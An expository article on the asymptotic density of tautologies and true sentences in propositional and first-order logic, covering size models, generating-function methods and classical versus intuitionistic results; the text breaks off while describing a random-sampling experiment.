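# Asymptotic density of true sentences in logical systems and zero-one laws

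## Two ways to ask how often sentences are true

The asymptotic density of true sentences in a formal language is the share of sentences of a given length that are true, in the limit as the length grows. A zero-one law is a theorem that, for every sentence of a given logic, the share of finite structures in which the sentence holds approaches 0 or 1 as the structures grow. Both subjects belong to the quantitative study of logic, in which mathematicians count formulas or structures.

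### Truth, validity and proof

Propositional logic has the simplest formal language. Its formulas consist of variables such as p and q, which stand for unspecified statements, and connectives such as ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). An assignment makes each variable true or false, which determines whether the whole formula is true. Of the four possible assignments to p and q, only one makes p ∧ q true. Every assignment makes p → p true, so it is a tautology.

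First-order logic adds variables x, y and so on, which range over objects, symbols such as < or ∈, which stand for relations between objects, and two quantifiers, ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). In the formula x < y both variables are free because no quantifier applies to them, and the formula is neither true nor false until someone picks objects for x and y. The formula ∀x ∃y (x < y) has no free variables, so it is a sentence.

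The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* starts from everyday sentences that express nothing true or false because some information about the meaning of their words is missing. In logic, a structure supplies the missing information. It consists of a non-empty domain of objects and a relation on that domain for each relation symbol. The sentence ∀x ∃y (x < y), "for every object there is a larger one", is true in the natural numbers but false in the structure that contains only the numbers 0 to 9, since nothing there is larger than 9. When mathematicians call a sentence of arithmetic true without naming a structure, they mean true in the natural numbers.

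A sentence is valid if it is true in every structure for its language. For example, ∀x (x = x) is valid, but ∀x ∃y (x < y) is not. Valid first-order sentences are roughly the counterpart of propositional tautologies.

A theory's theorems, or provable sentences, are those that one can derive from its axioms by fixed rules of inference, without appeal to any structure. Two classical results, both in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), connect provability with truth. By soundness, every sentence derivable from a set of axioms is true in every structure in which the axioms are true. By completeness, every sentence true in all those structures is derivable from the axioms. With no axioms, then, the provable sentences are exactly the valid ones.

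Truth in a particular structure is different from provability. If the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets (ZF) are consistent, they neither prove nor disprove the axiom of choice, which *A note on the asymptotic expressiveness of ZF and ZFC* (Bendkowski, 2020) uses as its example of an unsettled sentence. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as set out in *Incompleteness* (Calude, 2008), says that any axiom system that is finitely specified, rich enough to include arithmetic and free of false arithmetical theorems leaves some true sentence of arithmetic unproved. The share of arithmetical sentences that are true and the share that are provable are therefore separate quantities, and nothing guarantees that they are close.

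### Size and density

There are infinitely many sentences, so a share makes sense only if one counts finitely many at a time. Kostrzycka and Zaionc (2006), in *Asymptotic densities in logic and type theory*, accordingly equip a language with a norm, or size: a function that gives each formula a whole number, in such a way that only finitely many formulas have any given number. The asymptotic density of a set A of formulas is then

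μ(A) = lim (n → ∞) of [number of formulas in A of size n] ÷ [number of all formulas of size n],

if the limit exists. For a density among sentences, one counts only sentences above and below the line.

The share of tautologies can be counted by hand for small formulas built from one variable, p, and one connective, →, where the size of a formula is the number of times p occurs in it. The only formula of size 1 is p, which is not a tautology. The only formula of size 2 is p → p, which is a tautology. There are two formulas of size 3: p → (p → p) is a tautology, but (p → p) → p is false when p is false. Four of the five formulas of size 4 are tautologies, as are nine of the fourteen of size 5. The shares for sizes 1 to 5 are therefore 0, 1, 1/2, 4/5 and 9/14. They fluctuate at first but converge to about 0.72 as size increases.

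Some sets of formulas have no density. For example, the share of formulas of size n that have even size is 1 when n is even and 0 when n is odd, so it has no limit as n grows. Every set does have an upper density (the limsup, the highest value to which the share keeps returning, at least approximately) and a lower density (the liminf, the lowest such value). These are 1 and 0 for the formulas of even size, and a set has a density exactly when the two are equal.

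Grygiel, Idziak and Zaionc (2011), in *How big is BCI fragment of BCK logic*, use a similar but less artificial set, the implication formulas over k variables in which every variable occurs an even number of times. No such formula has odd size, so the set's lower density is 0. Among formulas of even size, the set's share tends to 1/2^(k−1), which is a half for two variables and a quarter for three. The set is useful to them because it contains every theorem of BCI, a weak logic of implication, so its upper density limits how common those theorems can be.

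Counting all formulas of size at most n, instead of exactly n, reduces the oscillation but does not remove it. With one variable, the number of implication formulas roughly quadruples at each step in size, so the largest formulas make up most of the running total, and the cumulative share of even-sized formulas keeps swinging between about 0.8 and 0.2.

The parity example is artificial, but limits also fail for deeper reasons. A programming language is called optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) proves that in every optimal language, the share of programs of length at most n that eventually halt has no limit as n grows, so the existence of a density has to be proved case by case.

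Even where it exists, a density is not quite a probability, because densities add up for two disjoint sets but need not for infinitely many. Each single formula has density 0, for example, but the set of all formulas has density 1. So no probability distribution over the whole language gives each set its density as its probability. "A random sentence" is shorthand for a sentence drawn uniformly from those of size n, in the limit as n goes to infinity.

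### Random sentences and random structures

In all of these examples, a random formula is judged by a fixed standard, which may be truth in one structure, validity, or provability from given axioms. One can also fix the sentence and vary the structure.

Suppose the structures are graphs, which are collections of vertices with edges between some pairs, and all graphs on n labelled vertices are equally likely. The sentence "some vertex has no edges" is true in half of the graphs on three vertices, 23 of the 64 on four, and a quarter of those on five. In general, the share is at most n/2^(n−1), because any of the n vertices could be isolated, and each has probability 1/2^(n−1) of missing all n − 1 possible edges. This bound is already below one in 25,000 at 20 vertices and tends to 0 as n grows, so the limiting probability of the sentence is 0.

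| | Random sentence | Random structure |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the sentence, drawn from all those of size n | the structure, drawn from all those with n elements |
| What stays fixed | the structure, logic or theory that decides whether the sentence counts | the sentence |
| Number sought | asymptotic density of a set of sentences | limiting probability of one sentence |
| Example | share of tautologies among implication formulas in one variable: about 0.72 | share of graphs with an isolated vertex: tends to 0 |

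Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Every first-order sentence about graphs has limiting probability 0 or 1 (this is the zero-one law for first-order logic), but this does not determine what fraction of long sentences have limiting probability 1. A sentence with limiting probability 1 also need not be valid. For example, "some two vertices have an edge between them" has limiting probability 1 because it fails in only one graph on n labelled vertices, but it is invalid because it fails in that graph, the one with no edges.

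The figure of 0.72 describes a population of formulas. Readers can just as easily make the reverse mistake of taking it for the chance that a given formula is true under a random assignment. That chance is 1 for p → p and 1/2 for p.

### Why a density needs a size model

Half of the whole numbers are even if they are listed in the usual order, but only a third are if the list puts two odd numbers before each even one. There is little reason to reorder the whole numbers, but formulas have no standard order to begin with. Someone has to choose the language, the notation for variables and the weight of each symbol, and these choices together make up the size model.

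The difficulty came up in May 2009 on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Timothy Chow asked whether one could make precise the idea that a random sentence of arithmetic is undecidable from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. Joe Shipman (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, suggested taking the proportion of such sentences among those of length N and finding its limit as N grows, but added that the answer would probably depend on exactly how the grammar was formulated. Harvey Friedman (2009), in *Unsoundness?/Random Sentences*, preferred to start with an easier question: how many tautologies in "not", "and" and "or" have at most n occurrences of letters? Read literally, even this count is infinite, because p ∨ ¬p, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, p ∨ ¬¬¬¬¬p and so on are all tautologies with just two occurrences of letters.

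When the language includes negation, Kostrzycka and Zaionc therefore count every symbol except parentheses. For one variable, with implication and negation, the density of tautologies is then about 0.42, compared with 0.72 for implication alone. The drop comes from the richer language, not the new way of counting. A formula whose only connective is implication always has one fewer arrow than it has variable occurrences, so both measures group these formulas the same way.

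Variable names also complicate the counting of first-order sentences, because there are infinitely many of them. ∃x ∀y (y ∉ x), "there is a set with no members", means the same as ∃y ∀z (z ∉ y), so the two should count as one sentence. Bendkowski uses N. G. de Bruijn's notation, which replaces each variable with the number of quantifiers between it and the quantifier that binds it. The sentence becomes ∃ ∀ (0 ∉ 1). If every symbol has weight one, and 1 is written as "the successor of 0", its size is 7: two quantifiers, a negation, the membership sign, and three symbols for the two indices. Bendkowski's calculations extend to other weights, but they do not carry over directly to binary indices or to sentences with named variables.

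The way size is measured can change a density from 1 to 0, as an example from the lambda calculus shows. The lambda calculus is a minimal programming language whose programs, called terms, consist of variables, function definitions and applications of one term to another. A term is strongly normalising if every way of running it ends. David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009), in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, gave variables size 0 and everything else size 1, and proved that the strongly normalising terms have density 1. Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorics of λ-terms*, made the size of each variable grow with its distance from the definition that introduces it, and found that the density is 0.

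The results conflict because the two size models treat distance differently. If the distance between a variable and its definition does not add to a term's size, variables tend to sit far from their definitions, and any particular self-contained term almost never appears inside a large random one. If distance does add to size, variables stay close to their definitions, and every fixed term appears inside almost every large one, including Ω, a short term that runs forever. David and colleagues counted only closed terms (those without free variables), whereas Bendkowski and colleagues counted all terms, but this does not explain the conflict. Closed terms are about 12.8 per cent of all terms under the second size model, so a set with density 0 among all terms also has density 0 among the closed ones.

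Not every weighting is admissible. Gittenberger and Gołębiewski (2015), in *On the number of lambda terms with prescribed size*, point out that if function definitions had zero weight, any number of them could be added to a term without changing its size, so infinitely many terms would have the same size. Even an admissible weighting can make a hard problem look easy, so a density is incomplete unless its size model is stated. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) describes a numbering of programs under which the proportion of hard cases of the halting problem tends to zero because trivially halping programs vastly outnumber them.

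Either number could be useful to a reasoner under logical uncertainty, who has to guess whether a sentence is true before finding a proof. The answer is already fixed, but the reasoner has not computed it. If the reasoner knows only the language and the length of the sentence, a density is a natural base rate, provided the reasoner encounters sentences with roughly the frequencies the size model assigns them. If the reasoner knows the sentence but not which of many large structures it describes, the limiting probability is more appropriate.

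## Counting tautologies with a fixed number of variables

The density of 0.72 for implication formulas in one variable can be derived in about a page of algebra. With more bookkeeping, the same algebra covers any fixed number of variables and most choices of connectives, so the one-variable case is worth working through in full.

### Implication and one variable

The size of a formula is again the number of occurrences of p. When p is true, every formula built from p and → is true, because an implication between two true statements is true. A formula that is also true when p is false is therefore a tautology. Any other formula has the same truth table as p, and we call it p-like.

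An implication A → B is false only if A is true and B is false. So A → B is p-like exactly when A is a tautology and B is p-like; otherwise it is a tautology.

That is all one needs to know about the logic, and the rest is counting. Let Fₙ be the number of formulas of size n, Tₙ the number of tautologies among them and Pₙ the number of p-like formulas. Every formula of size n > 1 has one main arrow, with i occurrences of p to its left and n − i to its right. Adding up the possibilities gives

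Fₙ = F₁Fₙ₋₁ + F₂Fₙ₋₂ + … + Fₙ₋₁F₁

Pₙ = T₁Pₙ₋₁ + T₂Pₙ₋₂ + … + Tₙ₋₁P₁

Tₙ = Fₙ − Pₙ

The starting point is the formula p, so F₁ = P₁ = 1 and T₁ = 0. Then P₂ = T₁P₁ = 0, which makes p → p a tautology. Next, P₃ = T₁P₂ + T₂P₁ = 0 + 1 = 1. At size 4, P₄ = T₁P₃ + T₂P₂ + T₃P₁ = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the one p-like formula is (p → (p → p)) → p. At size 5, P₅ = T₁P₄ + T₂P₃ + T₃P₂ + T₄P₁ = 0 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, which leaves nine tautologies out of fourteen formulas. A few more rows take only a minute:

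| Size | All formulas | p-like | Tautologies | Share of tautologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 0.643 |
| 6 | 42 | 11 | 31 | 0.738 |
| 7 | 132 | 41 | 91 | 0.689 |
| 8 | 429 | 120 | 309 | 0.720 |
| 9 | 1,430 | 421 | 1,009 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 4,862 | 1,381 | 3,481 | 0.716 |

The shares appear to settle down, but a table cannot prove that they do. For that, Zaionc (2005), in *On the Asymptotic Density of Tautologies in Logic of Implication and Negation*, uses generating functions. A generating function packs a whole sequence of counts into one power series, here F(x) = F₁x + F₂x² + F₃x³ + … and likewise T(x) and P(x). The gain is that multiplying two series produces exactly the sums above: the coefficient of xⁿ in T(x)P(x) is T₁Pₙ₋₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁P₁. The infinitely many recurrences shrink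 to three equations,

F = x + F²,  P = x + TP,  T = F − P,

where the lone x stands for the formula p. The first is a quadratic in F, and its solution with F(0) = 0 is F = (1 − s)/2, where s is short for √(1 − 4x). Replacing T by F − P in the second gives P² + (1 − F)P − x = 0, another quadratic. Since x = (1 − s²)/4, everything can go in terms of s:

T = [3 − s − √(5 + 2s − 3s²)] / 4.

How fast the coefficients of a power series grow depends on its singularities, the points where the function stops being smooth, and mainly on the one nearest to zero. For F that point is x = 1/4, where 1 − 4x = 0, so Fₙ grows roughly like 4ⁿ. T has the same singularity and another at x = −4/9, where 5 + 2s − 3s² = 0. The second is farther from zero, so its effect on the share shrinks exponentially as n grows.

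Near x = 1/4, s is small, and the two functions look like this:

F = 1/2 − (1/2)s

T = (3 − √5)/4 − (1/4)(1 + 1/√5)s + terms in s², s³ and so on.

Even powers of s contain no square root and so create no singularity at 1/4. The s³ term does, but its coefficients are smaller than those of s by a factor of about n. For large n only the terms in s matter, and Tₙ/Fₙ tends to the ratio of their coefficients:

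(1/4)(1 + 1/√5) ÷ (1/2) = (5 + √5)/10 ≈ 0.7236.

In *Statistics of implicational logic* (2003), Zaionc states this last step as a general lemma, simplified from a theorem by Gábor Szegő. If two generating functions share a single singularity nearest the origin, and both expand there in powers of the same square root, then the ratio of their nth coefficients tends to the ratio of their square-root terms.

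The shares in the table zigzag because the distant singularity at −4/9 contributes a term of about (−9/16)ⁿ, which changes sign at every step. By size 10 this term has shrunk to 0.003 in absolute value. The remaining error shrinks more slowly, at about 0.11/n, so the share for formulas with a hundred occurrences of p is still 0.001 below the limit.

A more intuitive route leads to the same number. Large random formulas in this model split very unevenly: almost always one side of the main arrow is long and the other is short. The long side is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and it is a tautology with the unknown limiting probability t. The short side follows a different distribution, in which each formula of size n has a weight of 4⁻ⁿ. The total weight is F(1/4) = 1/2 and the tautologies' part of it is T(1/4) ≈ 0.191, so the short side is a tautology with probability 0.382.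 The whole formula is p-like if its left side is a tautology and its right side is p-like, so

1 − t = ½ · t · 0.618 + ½ · 0.382 · (1 − t),

and the solution is again t ≈ 0.7236. Eom (2020), in *Computing the Density of Tautologies in Propositional Logic*, proves a general form of this relation, which links the limiting shares of classes of formulas to the values of their generating functions at the singularity.

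### The general method

With k variables there are 2ᵏ assignments of truth values, and so 2^(2ᵏ) truth functions: 4 for one variable, 16 for two, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. Each formula expresses one of them. The truth function of A → B depends only on those of A and B, and the same holds for every other connective. So if we sort the formulas by truth function, the generating function of each class is a polynomial in x and the generating functions of the classes, as in the earlier equation P = x + TP. This gives a finite system of polynomial equations, one for each truth function.

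Such systems soon become too large to solve by hand, but a theorem about their solutions makes that unnecessary if one only wants to know that a limit exists. It bears the names of Michael Drmota, Steven Lalley and Alan Woods, who arrived at versions of it in the 1990s; Lalley was studying random walks and Woods was counting trees. Suppose that the generating functions y₁(z), …, yᵣ(z) satisfy yⱼ = Φⱼ(z, y₁, …, yᵣ) for each j. Drmota (2010), in *Singularities for Systems of Functional Equations*, gives these conditions:

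- No Φⱼ has a negative coefficient.
- The system is not linear.
- The system is strongly connected, meaning that every yⱼ depends on every other, directly or through a chain of equations. No part of the system can be solved before the rest.
- There is a point with z₀ > 0 and all yⱼ > 0, inside the region where the Φⱼ converge, at which the equations hold and the matrix of partial derivatives of the Φⱼ with respect to the yᵢ has 1 as an eigenvalue and no eigenvalue of greater modulus.

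Then all the functions have a square-root singularity at the same point z₀. Near z₀, yⱼ(z) = gⱼ(z) − hⱼ(z)√(1 − z/z₀), where gⱼ and hⱼ are smooth and hⱼ is not zero.

The one-variable example meets the conditions once we replace T = F − P with T = P² + PT + T², which has no minus sign and whose terms correspond to the three ways to form a tautology. P and T depend on each other. At x = 1/4, each column of the derivative matrix sums to 2(P + T) = 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 1.

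To get densities from the theorem, we also need z₀ to be the only singularity at its distance from zero. Szegő's lemma then applies, and each truth function has a density proportional to its hⱼ. Every density is positive because no hⱼ is zero. So if these conditions hold and the connectives can express more than one truth function, the probability that a random formula in a fixed number of variables is a tautology tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 as its length grows.

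Without the extra requirement, the share of tautologies may have no limit. *Density of Tautologies in Logics with One Variable* (Aszalós and Herendi, 2012) gives the example of formulas built from p with negation and equivalence (↔, "if and only if"). Such a formula is a tautology exactly when it has an even number of negations and an odd number of equivalences. If size is the number of symbols, not counting parentheses, every tautology then has odd size (the paper prints "even", but p ↔ p has three symbols). The share of tautologies is 0 at every even size and tends to 1/2 along the odd sizes, so it has no limit. This corresponds to a second singularity at −z₀, as far from zero as the one at z₀.

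Pivoteau and Salvy (2025), in *Effective Asymptotics of Combinatorial Systems*, prove that when generating functions come from combinatorial systems like these, this kind of periodicity is the only source of extra singularities at the critical distance, and the periods can be computed from the equations. They also give algorithms that compute the asymptotic growth of the counts from the equations. For systems built only from unions and products, which include all those in this section, the algorithms don't depend on any unproved conjecture.

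The method works only if the number of classes is finite. *On the density of truth in modal logics* (Kostrzycka, 2006) states this requirement for modal logics, which add an operator for "necessarily". In the modal logic S5, the formulas in one variable fall into finitely many equivalence classes, so the method works. In S4 they fall into infinitely many, so Kostrzycka turned to stronger systems that have finitely many. The same difficulty is more serious for sentences with quantifiers.

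### How much the connectives matter

Aszalós and Herendi wanted to know how many randomly generated formulas would be tautologies, because one of them was developing software for an introductory logic course that had to generate such formulas. They began by listing the first ten million formulas, then computed the counts for the first 10¹⁰⁰, and finally found exact limits using generating functions.

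The first two rows of the table are Zaionc's results, and the rest are theirs. All the formulas have one variable, and size is the number of symbols, not counting parentheses. NAND means "not both" and NOR means "neither … nor".

| Connectives | Tautologies | Contradictions | Equivalent to p | Equivalent to ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → | 0.724 | 0 | 0.276 | 0 |
| ¬, → | 0.423 | 0.163 | 0.215 | 0.198 |
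| ¬, ∨ | 0.551 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.095 |
| ¬, ∧ | 0.194 | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.095 |
| ¬, ∧, ∨ | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.325 | 0.153 |
| ¬, ∧, → | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.278 | 0.159 |
| ¬, ∧, →, ↔ | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.278 | 0.178 |
| NAND | 0.338 | 0.054 | 0.239 | 0.369 |
| NOR | 0.054 | 0.338 | 0.239 | 0.369 |

Every row except the first describes a language that can express all four truth functions of p, yet the density of tautologies varies among them by a factor of ten. The contrast is greatest between NAND and NOR. Logicians usually treat these two as alike because each can by itself express every truth function in any number of variables. This guarantees that some formula expresses each function, but it doesn't determine how many formulas do. That number depends on the connective's truth table, and NAND is true in three of its four rows while NOR is true in only one.

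A NOR formula is a tautology only if both of its halves are contradictions. A NAND formula is a tautology if either half is a contradiction, or if one half is equivalent to p and the other to ¬p. Of the 16 ways to assign the two halves to the four classes (tautologies, contradictions, and formulas equivalent to p or to ¬p), nine give a tautology under NAND and one does under NOR. The shortest NAND tautologies, such as p NAND (p NAND p), have three occurrences of p, while the shortest NOR tautologies have six.

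The two rows contain the same numbers, with the columns for tautologies and contradictions exchanged, because replacing every NAND in a formula by NOR has the same effect as exchanging "true" and "false" everywhere in its truth table. Tautologies become contradictions and vice versa, while formulas equivalent to p or to ¬p remain so. The density of NOR tautologies is therefore the density of NAND contradictions. A NAND formula is a contradiction exactly when both its halves are tautologies. Long formulas split unevenly into a long half, which is a tautology with probability 0.338, and a short half, which is a tautology with probability only 0.159 because it is often just p or p NAND p. The density is the product of these probabilities, 0.054.

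The same exchange converts the language with "not" and "and" into the language with "not" and "or". It maps a language with all three connectives to itself, so tautologies and contradictions are equally common in that language, each with density 0.261.

Adding negation to implication lowers the density of tautologies, although every implication formula that was a tautology remains one. The number of formulas with n symbols grows roughly like 3ⁿ with negation but only like 2ⁿ without it, and Zaionc concludes that the tautologies without negation have density 0 even among the tautologies of the larger language. About a third of all long formulas in that language begin with a negation sign, so negations of tautologies make up 0.423/3 ≈ 0.141 of all formulas. These are most of the contradictions, which implication alone cannot produce.

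The density also depends on how negation is treated. Drmota computes it for formulas built from p and ¬p with "and" and "or", where negation appears only in ¬p and ¬p has the same length as p. Tautologies then have density 1/(2√3) ≈ 0.289, compared with 0.261 when negation counts as a symbol and can be applied to any formula.

Intuitionistic logic accepts a formula only if it has a constructive proof, so it rejects ¬¬p → p. *Asymptotic Properties of Logics* (Zaionc, 2003) reports that about 39.5 per cent of all one-variable formulas in implication and negation are intuitionistic theorems, which is 93 per cent of the classical tautologies. With implication alone, the two logics have identical generating functions in one variable, so they have the same number of theorems of each size. Since every intuitionistic theorem is a classical tautology, these equal counts prove that the two sets of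 theorems are the same.

### More than one variable

For implication and negation over k variables, Eom labels each formula with the set of assignments that make it false. Negation replaces this set with its complement. The implication φ → ψ is false when φ is true and ψ is false, so its set is the set for ψ minus the set for φ. A formula is a tautology when its set is empty. With three variables, 27 of the 111 formulas of length 5 are tautologies.

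The Drmota–Lalley–Woods theorem guarantees that a density exists for every k, but finding it seems to require solving a system of 2^(2ᵏ) quadratic equations. In general, such systems have no solution in terms of roots. Eom (2023), in *Computing the density of tautologies*, gives the example x = z², y = x², z = yz + ρ, which reduces to the fifth-degree equation z⁵ − z + ρ = 0.

The equations for formulas are easier to handle because they can be solved in layers. Suppose we ignore some of the assignments and group together formulas that agree on all the others. Negation and implication are still well defined on these groups, since the value of φ → ψ under an assignment depends only on the values of φ and ψ under that assignment. If we ignore every assignment, all formulas fall into a single group, whose generating function satisfies the quadratic equation W = kz + zW + zW² and has its nearest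 singularity at 1/(2√k + 1). Taking one assignment back into account splits the group in two, and another quadratic, whose coefficients are already known, determines how the generating function divides between the two parts. Eom continues in this way until no assignment is ignored, and each unknown along the way requires at most one more quadratic equation.

The density of tautologies can therefore always be written exactly using whole numbers, arithmetic operations and square roots. For one variable, the expression involves √13, √17 and √221. For k variables, it contains nearly 2ᵏ nested roots, so Eom gives only decimal values for two or more variables.

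Besides this exact method, Eom offers an approximate one, the s-cut. The obvious way to estimate a density is to count all formulas of some length s and divide, but the error of that estimate falls only in proportion to 1/s. The s-cut gets more out of the same counts by using the way long formulas split. If one half of a long formula has length at most s, the exact counts show how often that half belongs to each class. If both halves are longer than s, the method assumes that both already follow the limiting densities. This gives a set of equations for the densities themselves, which a computer solves by repeated substitution. Eom proves that the solutions converge to the true densities if the substitution step reliably brings different guesses closer together, and the computed cases behave accordingly:

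| Variables | Truth functions | Density of tautologies | Direct count at length 200 | s-cut from lengths up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4232 | 0.4210 | 0.4243 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.3321 | 0.3293 | 0.3345 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.2700 | 0.2670 | 0.2732 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.2256 | – | – |

For one variable, the s-cut computed from formulas of up to ten symbols is about twice as accurate as a direct count at 200 symbols. For three variables, the two methods are about equally accurate.

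The density of tautologies falls with each new variable, but far more slowly than the number of truth functions rises. Tautologies make up more than a fifth of all long formulas in four variables, whereas their density would be 1/65,536 if all truth functions were equally common. With two, three or four variables, tautologies are the most common class and contradictions the second most common. With one variable, contradictions are the rarest of the four classes.

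The exact method is practical only for a small number of variables, because its recursion runs through every set of assignments, and five variables have more than four billion such sets. In 2023 Eom left open whether the exact density can be computed in practice for five or more variables. Large numbers of variables require a different approach, which identifies the tautologies that make up most of the count. For formulas built from implication alone, *Classical and intuitionistic logic are asymptotically identical* uses this approach to show that the density is close to 1/k when the number of variables, k, is large.

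## What a typical long tautology looks like

Almost all of the tautologies counted in this density of 1/k are true because their conclusion is one of their assumptions.

### Premises and goals

Any implication formula can be unrolled along its right-hand side until only a variable remains, which gives it the form

A₁ → (A₂ → (… → (Aₘ → p) …)).

The formulas A₁ to Aₘ are its premises and the variable p is its goal. The formula is false exactly when every premise is true and the goal is false. In a simple tautology, at least one premise is the goal variable, as in q → (p → ((r → q) → p)). This formula cannot be false, because p would have to be both true and false.

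Zaionc (2005), in *Probability distribution for simple tautologies*, found that a long random formula has exactly m premises with probability m/2^(m+1), however many variables there are. The average is three, and 89 per cent of long formulas have between one and five. Since long formulas split very unevenly, one premise contains nearly all of the formula's length and the other m − 1 are short. A short premise is a single variable with probability 1/2, and that variable is the goal with probability 1/k. Each short premise therefore has a chance of 1/(2k) of being the goal, and a formula with m premises escapes being a simple tautology with probability (1 − 1/(2k))^(m−1). Weighting this by the probability of m premises and adding up over all m gives

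Σ m/2^(m+1) · (1 − 1/(2k))^(m−1) = (2k/(2k + 1))².

The density of simple tautologies is what remains:

1 − (2k/(2k + 1))² = (4k + 1)/(2k + 1)².

For large k, the density of simple tautologies is roughly 1/k. A long formula has two short premises on average, so an average of one premise is a single variable, which matches the goal with probability 1/k. For k = 1, the density is 5/9, or 0.556. All tautologies in one variable have density 0.724, so more than three quarters of them are simple even when k = 1.

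Each additional premise is another chance for one of the premises to be the goal. Simple tautologies therefore have more premises than other formulas, about five on average when k is large. Zaionc uses this to estimate the probability that a formula with m premises is a tautology as 1 − ((2k − 1)/2k)^(m−1). With ten variables, this gives 10 per cent for a formula with three premises and 62 per cent for one with twenty. The estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out every tautology that is not simple. It also has little practical use, since anyone counting the premises could check at the same time whether one of them is the goal.

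### Why there is little room for other tautologies

This shows only that the density of tautologies is at least about 1/k. *Classical and intuitionistic logic are asymptotically identical* gets an upper bound by counting formulas that cannot be tautologies.

Each premise is itself a formula with its own goal. Suppose the goal of the whole formula is p and no premise has p as its goal. If p is false and every other variable is true, then every premise is true, because its goal is true, so the whole formula is false. These simple non-tautologies have density k(k − 1)/(k + 1)², which is about 1 − 3/k. The remaining formulas have density about 3/k. Simple tautologies account for about 1/k, which leaves about 2/k unaccounted for.

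Most of these non-tautologies look like (q → p) → p, with other premises added. The formula's goal is p, and exactly one of its premises, C, also has goal p. C is not p itself, so it has premises of its own. Let D be the first of these and q its goal. The variable q is different from p, and neither is the goal of any other premise of the whole formula or of any premise of D. If p and q are false and every other variable is true, then D is false, so C is true. The other premises are also true, so the whole formula is false. Formulas of this kind have density 2k(k − 1)²/(k + 2)⁴, or about 2/k for large k.

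Only 1/k remains, apart from terms of order 1/k², and the simple tautologies already account for that. So the proportion of tautologies that are simple tends to 1 as k grows. The exact formulas show how quickly the bounds close:

| Variables | Density of simple tautologies | Density of all tautologies is at most | Simple share of tautologies is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0930 | 0.1781 | 52% |
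| 100 | 0.00993 | 0.01140 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.001015 | 98% |

### Classical tautologies without a constructive proof

Intuitionistic logic rejects the law of excluded middle, p ∨ ¬p. Implication alone cannot express this law, but it can express a relative of it, Peirce's law:

((p → q) → p) → p.

Peirce's law is a classical tautology with no constructive proof. We can verify this by letting each variable stand for an open set of real numbers, which is a set that contains a small interval around each of its points. A → B then stands for the largest open set whose points all lie outside A or inside B. An intuitionistically valid formula stands for the whole number line for every choice of open sets. For Peirce's law, let p be all the numbers except 0 and let q be the empty set. Then p → q is the largest open set inside {0}, which is empty. So (p → q) → p is the whole line, and the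 complete formula stands for p, which lacks 0.

Every simple tautology is intuitionistically valid. A constructive proof of an implication is a method for turning proofs of the premises into a proof of the goal. In a simple tautology one of the premises is the goal, so the method returns the proof of that premise. Almost all classical tautologies are simple when k is large, so the share that are intuitionistically valid tends to 1 as k grows.

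For a fixed number k of variables, the share of classical tautologies that are also intuitionistically valid is 1 only when k = 1. With two or more variables, the formula ((p → T) → p) → p is classically but not intuitionistically valid whenever T is a simple non-tautology whose goal is not p. Formulas of this form have a small but positive density. Genitrini, Kozik and Matecki (2008) found in *On the density and the structure of the Peirce-like formulae* that, for large k, the upper and lower densities of the formulas valid only in classical logic are both close to 1/(2k²). This is about 1/(2k) of all tautologies, or one in 200 with a hundred variables. Nearly all of these formulas are Peirce's law with extra premises inserted around it and inside it.

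### Formulas with no limit on their variables

Someone who writes a very long formula will probably use more than ten variables. Genitrini and Kozik (2012) make this objection to the fixed-k model in *In the full propositional logic, 5/8 of classical tautologies are intuitionistically valid*. The alternative is to allow any number of variables but to treat formulas as the same if they differ only in the names of their variables, like p → (q → p) and r → (s → r). This gives two formulas of size 2 (p → p and p → q), ten of size 3 and 75 of size 4.

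Genitrini, Kozik and Zaionc analyse this model in *Intuitionistic vs Classical Tautologies, Quantitative Comparison*. A formula of size n consists of an arrangement of arrows and a division of the n variable occurrences into groups that share a name. There are B(n) such divisions, where B(n) is the nth Bell number. Two given occurrences have the same name with probability B(n − 1)/B(n), which is approximately log(n)/n and replaces 1/k. A long formula still has one single-variable premise on average, so the share of formulas that are simple tautologies is also about log(n)/n.

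Any other tautology requires at least two coincidences among its variables. The share of such formulas is at most of order (log(n)/n)², which is negligible by comparison. So almost all tautologies are again simple, and the share that are intuitionistically valid again tends to 1.

The two theorems sound alike, but neither implies the other:

- With k variables, the size of the formulas goes to infinity first and k goes to infinity afterwards. Tautologies have a positive density for each k, and from two variables on, a positive fraction of them have no constructive proof.
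- Up to renaming, there is only one limit, in the size. The intuitionistic share of tautologies tends to exactly 1, but tautologies themselves have density 0.

Going further and counting logically equivalent formulas as one would not help. All tautologies are equivalent to each other, so only one would be left to count, as Kontchakov, Kuijer and Wolter (2026) point out in *The Density of Interpolants in Modal Logic*.

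### Lescanne's experiment

Limits do not show how formulas behave at practical sizes, so Lescanne (2021), in *Almost All Classical Theorems Are Intuitionistic*, drew 20,000 random implication formulas of size 100, treating formulas that differ only in variable names as the same. For each formula, one algorithm chose the arrangement of arrows uniformly at random, and another randomly chose which of the hundred variable occurrences shared a variable.

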